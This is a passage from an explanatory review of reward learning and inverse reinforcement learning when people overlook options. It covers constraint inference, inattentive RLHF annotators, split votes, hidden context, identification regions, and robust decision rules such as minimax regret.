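The method works only if every demonstration respects the constraint. If one shopper in a thousand notices the large packet and buys it, the method can no longer rule it out for anyone. It therefore suits constraints that apply to everybody, such as locked doors and speed limits, better than inattention, which varies from person to person. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a neural network estimates the probability that each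 action is allowed, with a penalty for ruling out too much.

### Forbidden or merely disliked

Even when the reward function is known, several sets of constraints can explain the same behaviour. A driver who takes a detour may be avoiding one closed junction or a whole closed district. Researchers usually prefer the smallest set that explains the demonstrations, but it may not be the true one. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out that these methods are designed to reproduce the expert's behaviour rather than to discover the constraints behind it.

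When the reward function is unknown too, the robot cannot tell whether people avoid something because they can't do it or because they dislike it. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two paths. Suppose the shorter path is worth 10 and the longer one 9, but an expert always takes the longer one. The expert may be unable to use the shorter path, or it may have a drawback that lowers its value to the expert by, say, 1.5.

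Both explanations fit the demonstrations, but they lead to different behaviour if conditions change. Suppose the longer path is now worth only 8. A robot that learned a constraint will still take it, but one that learned a penalty of 1.5 will take the shorter path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. Taking the shorter path is dangerous if it crosses a weak bridge, but avoiding it wastes time if it is just muddy.

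Treating constraints as penalties simplifies the calculation because the robot can use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the resulting reward function may not carry over to settings where the constraints or the effects of actions are different. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and also found a trade-off between simplicity and how well the results carry over to new settings.

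A learned constraint may also fail to carry over. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver whose true constraint is not to hit a tree. A careful driver also never gets so close at high speed that a crash is unavoidable. Control engineers call the set of all states in which failure is unavoidable the *backward reachable tube*.

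Qadri and colleagues prove that the best behaviour is the same whether the driver avoids only the collisions or the whole tube. Anyone who enters the tube will crash, and the tube includes the collisions, so a driver who avoids either also avoids the other. We therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which constraint the driver had in mind, and under idealised conditions the standard method learns the whole tube.

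The tube depends on the vehicle. Suppose a truck needs 80 metres to stop and a car needs 40. A constraint learned from truck drivers would make the car brake earlier than it needs to, while one learned from car drivers would let the truck brake too late to avoid the tree.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to estimate constraints and preferences together. It criticises earlier methods for assuming that all demonstrations come from one type of expert with a known reward function. Its own method groups demonstrations with similar preferences, estimates a reward function for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share.

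This helps to separate what nobody can do from what only some people avoid. But a route that everyone dislikes could still look like a forbidden one. And if half the drivers have never heard of a good route, the method may treat their ignorance as a difference in taste, because it assumes all drivers face the same constraints.

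## Using bounds to learn rewards and values from behaviour

A designer who does not know which options people considered can make weaker assumptions about those options and accept a set of possible reward functions instead of a single one. Barseghyan and colleagues derived their bounds for consumers. The calculations below that apply these bounds to annotators and demonstrations are illustrations, not published results. Published work on reward learning mostly studies other reasons why feedback leaves the reward uncertain, and these remain even when people consider every option.

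### When an annotator weighs only one answer

Developers train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A *reward model* learns to score answers so that the scores predict these picks, and the developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry* formula, which is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options.

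The developer knows which two answers the annotator was shown. But an annotator in a hurry may read only the first answer and pick it, in which case their choice set has only one option.

Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A over answer B, and each annotator has at most a 10% chance of weighing only one answer, whatever they prefer. Let s be the share who prefer A. The earlier inequality for people who may have only one option becomes

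0.70 ≤ s + 0.10(1 − s),

so s is at least 66.7%. The same reasoning for the 30% who chose B shows that s is at most 77.8%. If the 10% limit holds only on average, s can be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

A has a clear majority throughout both intervals. The next table shows how high the limit on inattention must be for an even split to be possible.

| Share who chose A | Limit for each annotator | Limit on average |
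|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 5% |
| 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% |

A developer can trust a vote of 90% even if annotators are often careless, but can trust a vote of 55% only with good evidence that nearly all of them read both answers.

Showing the answers in random order can provide some of this evidence. Suppose annotators choose A 75% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. If all inattentive annotators pick the first answer, then 10% of annotators are inattentive. The 65% who choose A when it comes second must have read both answers and preferred A, and the 25% who choose B when it comes second must prefer B. The share who prefer A is then between 65% and 75%, or about 72% if inattention is unrelated to taste. If some annotators always picked the second answer, they would partly offset those who always pick the first, and the estimate of inattention would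 be too low.

None of this helps with answers that nobody saw. Annotators who prefer A to B may think both are poor, and there may be a much better answer that the chatbot never produced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons identify differences in reward only for the answers they cover. It concludes that the reward in RLHF is partially identified and depends on how the method combines different people's choices.

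### Differences that annotators miss

An annotator may also read both answers and miss the difference that matters, such as a false claim in a fluent paragraph. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. The vote can be nearly even in both cases, and a standard reward model then scores the answers as about equally good.

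In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing A over B are

η + β × (reward of A − reward of B),

where β measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a tendency to favour one answer regardless of its reward, for example because of its format. A 70% vote for A corresponds to log odds of about 0.85. With no such tendency, the reward difference is 0.85 if β is 1 but 8.5 if β is 0.1. More votes would measure the 0.85 more precisely without separating the two factors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) faces the same problem with annotators who differ in reliability, and solves it by fixing part of the scale in advance.

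If attention varies between comparisons, the reward model can rank answers in the wrong order even when most people choose the better answer in every comparison. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is third, but A is long and technical, so people find it hard to compare with the others. With log odds from one of Xing's examples, A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, while B gets 88% against C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first.

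The model ranks B above A because it ranks answers by their average share of the votes, which is 60% for A and 64% for B. B leads because it beats C easily, which has no bearing on whether B is better than A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a model ranks answers this way if it can give any score to any answer and all pairs are equally common. The rule is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting method that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot.

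Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the log odds of model X beating Y and of Y beating Z would add up to those of X beating Z. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. A single score per model therefore doesn't fit the votes, although the misfit is small. Xing acknowledges that this is weak evidence of inattention, because combining votes from different people on different prompts could have the same effect.

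Response times may help to separate close comparisons from hidden differences. Xing used an earlier experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, and the choice itself gave almost none. The task was visual, so the result may not apply to written answers, where a quick choice could mean that the annotator noticed nothing wrong.

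The limit on inattention from the previous example can cover overlooked flaws if it includes every pick that goes against what the annotator would prefer on reflection. But if most annotators miss the same flaw, any low limit is wrong for that comparison. The developer would need experts to check some of the answers to measure how often ordinary annotators go wrong.

### What lies behind a split vote

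The annotator example assumed that everyone prefers one answer to the other. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) drop this assumption in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and ask what we can learn from anonymous votes when some people have no preference and others change their minds. They assume that people with no preference choose each answer with equal probability. Three very different populations can then produce the same 70% vote for A.

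| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives different answers when asked twice | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 70% each time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Nobody in the third population prefers B, although B gets 30% of the votes. A developer might treat the disagreement as noise in the first population, train a chatbot that adapts to each user in the second, and in the third ask users what they want.

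Saravanan and colleagues derive the exact set of possibilities. Let μ be the share of votes for A minus the share for B. Let α be the share of responses that express no preference, and let τ be the variance across annotators of their average vote, counting A as 1, B as −1 and no preference as 0. Votes reveal μ but leave every combination with

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For the 70% vote, μ is 0.4, so the sharp identification region includes any α up to 0.6 and any τ up to 0.84 − α.

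Shrinking the region to a single point requires both asking the same annotators twice and allowing them to decline. Asking twice identifies τ, which is twice the difference between the second and third columns of the table, and allowing people to decline identifies α. Saravanan and colleagues have tested their method only on synthetic data. Repeated questions also cannot separate lasting tastes from lasting inattention, because an annotator who always skips the longer answer will give the same vote twice, as will one who dislikes long answers.

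*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a broad class of estimators cannot in general recover how much reward differences vary between people, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue for richer feedback than choices between two answers, because these can mix up the preferences of different groups. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as still an open question when the preferences of a varied population can be identified from sparse and conflicting comparisons.

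### Hidden context and the strength of preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed or what they noticed. Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit the grant, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

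We cannot tell from the votes how much each group gains or loses. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and mentioning the grant lowers each of their rewards by 1 unit. If each low-income student gains 10 units, the average effect is a gain of 1.2. If each gains only 2, the average effect is a loss of 0.4. In both cases, 80% of users vote against mentioning the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average reward from comparisons alone, however many it has. This problem is separate from limited attention, since it remains even when every user reads both answers carefully. An analyst could bound the average by assuming limits on how strong preferences can be. For example, if a low-income student gains between 2 and 10 units, the average effect is between −0.4 and 1.2, so whether it is positive or negative depends on the size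 of that gain.

The average is not always the right target, because it can give great weight to a few people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. The Borda count gives such people less weight. Better estimates of people's preferences do not settle which rule to use, because that choice depends on how to treat people who disagree.

### What a demonstration shows

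Demonstrations are harder to bound than comparisons because the feasible set is much larger. Suppose a van driver visits 21 stops and can take either the main road or the back roads on each of the 20 legs, which gives about a million possible routes. If the designer assumes only that the driver considered at least two of them (κ = 2), D* contains every route except the driver's least favourite, so the designer learns only that the chosen route is not the worst.

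Raising κ helps little. If a driver compared 1,000 of the million routes, far more than anyone would, the chosen route beats at least 999 others but could still be worse than almost all the rest. To conclude that it is among the best 1%, the designer would have to assume that the driver considered more than 99% of all routes.

If the 1,000 routes are instead a random sample, the best of them is in the top 1% of all routes with a probability of more than 99.99%. But drivers consider the roads they know rather than a random sample, and those roads may all have the same drawback. When feasible sets are large, it is much more useful to know how options come to a person's attention than how many there were.

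Even a few known alternatives are useful. If a navigation app recorded the three routes it showed a driver, and the driver looked at all three, the choice shows that the driver prefers one route to two specific others. This can rule out a reward function that ranks a rejected route above the chosen one. An analyst who knew only that the driver compared three routes, but not which ones, could rule out a reward function only if it ranked the chosen route last or second to last.

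The designer might instead assume that the driver considered only *local deviations*, the 20 routes that differ from the chosen one on a single leg. If the reward for a route is the sum of the rewards for its legs, and no single change would improve it, the route is the best of the million. This conclusion can fail when the reward for one leg depends on the others. Suppose a toll pass costs £10 a day, and each leg on the main road saves time worth £1. A driver on back roads would lose £9 by switching one leg but gain £10 by switching all 20, so a driver who considers one change at a time would stay on the back roads.

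A natural order among the options can help in a similar way. Suppose drivers differ only in how much they value time and choose among 1,000 speeds, under the same conditions as the broadband customers. A driver who prefers one speed to the next lower and the next higher then prefers it to all the others, so the designer needs to assume only that the driver considered those two neighbours. Without this assumption, the order does not help much, because with κ = 2 the two remaining inequalities concern only the fastest and slowest speeds.

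Observing people in different environments also narrows the set. If a driver pays a £2 toll to save ten minutes on Monday but refuses a £6 toll for the same saving on Tuesday, ten minutes are worth between £2 and £6 to the driver. This assumes that the driver considered both roads on both days and that the value of the driver's time didn't change. If the driver may not have considered the toll road on Tuesday, the upper limit disappears.

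When people do not notice everything, there may be no reward function that fits their behaviour, which is a problem even for a designer who only wants to predict it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives an example from a simple driving simulation. It generated 100 trajectories from a driver with limited attention, then looked for the reward weights, amount of randomness and discount rate that best explained them. The best fit did not capture the driver's behaviour.

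### Two reasons for a set of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has its own version of an identification region, the *feasible set* of rewards, which contains every reward function that is equally plausible given the feedback. This is different from the feasible set of options D. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the feasible set of rewards for several kinds of feedback. If an expert behaves optimally, the set contains every reward function under which no behaviour earns more than the expert's. Each further piece of feedback has its own feasible set, and the true reward function must lie in all of them.

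This set contains many reward functions even if the expert considers every option and the designer has unlimited data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One reason is *potential shaping*, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. If γ is 1 and the number for a town is 5, a driver gains 5 on entering the town and loses 5 on leaving it. These additions cancel along the way, so the total rewards of all trips with the same start and end change by the same amount, and the best trip stays the same.

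The feasible set arises because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, whereas the bounds of Barseghyan and colleagues are wide because the same preferences can lead to different behaviour, depending on the options a person considers.

Potential shaping does no harm in the environment where the robot learned because, as Skalse and Abate note, every shaped version of the reward ranks all behaviours the same way. Missing options can do harm even there. In the peanut example, the two explanations rank the packets in opposite orders.

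Both kinds of uncertainty can occur together. A designer who does not know the choice set would have to include every reward function under which the demonstration is the best option in some admissible choice set. This larger set contains the ordinary feasible set, because the expert may have considered every option. With κ = 2 and a million routes, the larger set contains nearly every reward function.

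Bounding the loss from missed options may work better than bounding their number. Lazzati and Metelli include feedback from an expert whose behaviour falls short of the best by at most a known amount t. They do not connect this with attention, but it suits the problem well. A designer may not know how many routes a driver overlooked but still be confident that the chosen route is within ten minutes of the fastest.

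### Acting on a set of rewards

The robot has to act even if the designer cannot tell which reward function is right. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the behaviour whose largest possible loss is smallest instead. When the task is to find the best behaviour, the loss is the reward the robot gives up by not doing what is best under the true reward function. Decision theorists call this loss regret and the rule *minimax regret*. Under another cautious rule, *maximin*, the robot chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward.

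The two rules can give different results. Suppose a delivery robot has narrowed the customer's possible reward functions to two, one that mainly rewards speed and one that mainly rewards quiet.

| Route | Reward if speed matters | Reward if quiet matters | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Medium | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Maximin chooses the slow route, which guarantees a reward of 4. Minimax regret chooses the medium route, because that route gives up at most 2 units, while the slow one would give up 6 if speed matters. A robot that picked one of the two reward functions arbitrarily would take either the fast route or the slow one.

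When rewards are inferred from behaviour, maximin can depend on a number that choices cannot reveal. Adding the same number to every reward in the third column would not change anyone's choices. But adding 10 would make the worst rewards 10, 8 and 4, and maximin would then choose the fast route. Regret would stay the same because the best reward in that column would also rise by 10. Multiplying a column does change regret, so minimax regret also needs a common scale. Lazzati and Metelli provide one by limiting the reward for each step to between 0 and 1.

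A weakness of minimax regret is that an option the robot would never take can change its choice. Suppose a fourth route, through a park, is worth 0 if speed matters and 10 if quiet matters. The largest regrets are now 9 for the fast route, 7 for the medium one, 6 for the slow one and 10 for the park. The robot switches from the medium route to the slow one, even though neither route has changed. The list of options therefore matters for the robot's own decision as well as for interpreting people's choices.

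A developer can choose between two answers even without knowing which one most people prefer. Suppose 70% of annotators chose A and up to 25% on average considered only one answer, so the share who prefer A is between 45% and 95%. The developer has to give everyone the same answer and wants to satisfy as many people as possible. At worst, choosing A would satisfy 10 percentage points fewer people than choosing B, while choosing B could satisfy 90 points fewer than choosing A. Maximin and minimax regret therefore both favour A.

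When even the best choice has a large worst-case loss, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback if possible. They use the size of this loss to measure how uninformative the existing feedback is for the task. A set of rewards that is precise enough for one decision may be useless for another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related form of caution with language models. They trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of the pairs. Their own method estimates a range of scores for each answer. Comparing answers by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13.4%,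 but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

When answers were compared by average score, the same model ranked the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of pairs, so the improvement came from the cautious use of the range. The method reports one distribution of scores for each answer, based on assumptions about how scores produce votes. Other distributions could fit the votes equally well, so the range is not an identification region.

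### When leaving out an option expresses a value

So far, an option that someone did not consider has counted as missing information. One objection is that people often exclude options because of what they value. A vegetarian may skip the meat dishes on a menu, and an honest accountant may never consider falsifying the books. A robot that ignores these exclusions may overlook some of the strongest evidence of what people care about.

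The bounds remain correct in such cases because they allow choice sets to depend on preferences. For example, Barseghyan and colleagues mention *elimination by aspects*, in which people discard options that lack a required feature. But the bounds can be much wider than necessary. Suppose a menu offers steak, fish, lentils and salad, and a vegetarian compares the lentils with the salad and orders the lentils. With κ = 2, her order shows only that lentils are not her least favourite dish. If the robot knows that she ruled out the steak and the fish on principle, it can conclude that lentils are her first choice, because ruling those dishes out counts as considering and rejecting them.

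This conclusion depends on whether the ranking describes what she enjoys or what she thinks she should eat. "Preference" can mean either, so the designer has to choose. She might enjoy the steak more than the lentils and still think eating it is wrong. A robot that orders her dinner should follow her judgement about what to eat, while a company developing a meat substitute may want to know which flavours she likes.

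However, treating every exclusion as a value would be a mistake, because it assumes that people considered everything. That assumption led the robot in the peanut example to conclude that the shopper liked flashy packaging.

The robot can often find out why someone left an option out by mentioning it. A shopper who missed the large packet of peanuts will probably take it once the robot points it out, and a vegetarian will still refuse the steak. This test can mislead when people leave options out to protect themselves. Someone who has blocked gambling websites might place a bet if the robot opened one. The bet would show what they do when tempted, but the block is better evidence of how they want to live, so the robot should ask about the block instead of removing it.

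As with the closed and muddy paths, it matters whether the robot records an exclusion as a constraint or as a dislike. If it records a dislike of meat, a big enough discount on steak could outweigh that dislike. If it mistakenly infers a constraint when the person just overlooked an option, it would never suggest that option, even though the person might want it. Until the robot knows the reason for an exclusion, it can avoid the excluded option and ask about it when the potential gain justifies the interruption.

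Annotators also exclude options. One may decline to choose between two answers because both are insulting, and another because both seem equally good. Saravanan and colleagues count both as responses without a preference, and they caution against treating every such response as evidence that the options cannot be compared. A single button for declining would record how often annotators decline, but the developer would need a separate button for each reason to learn why.
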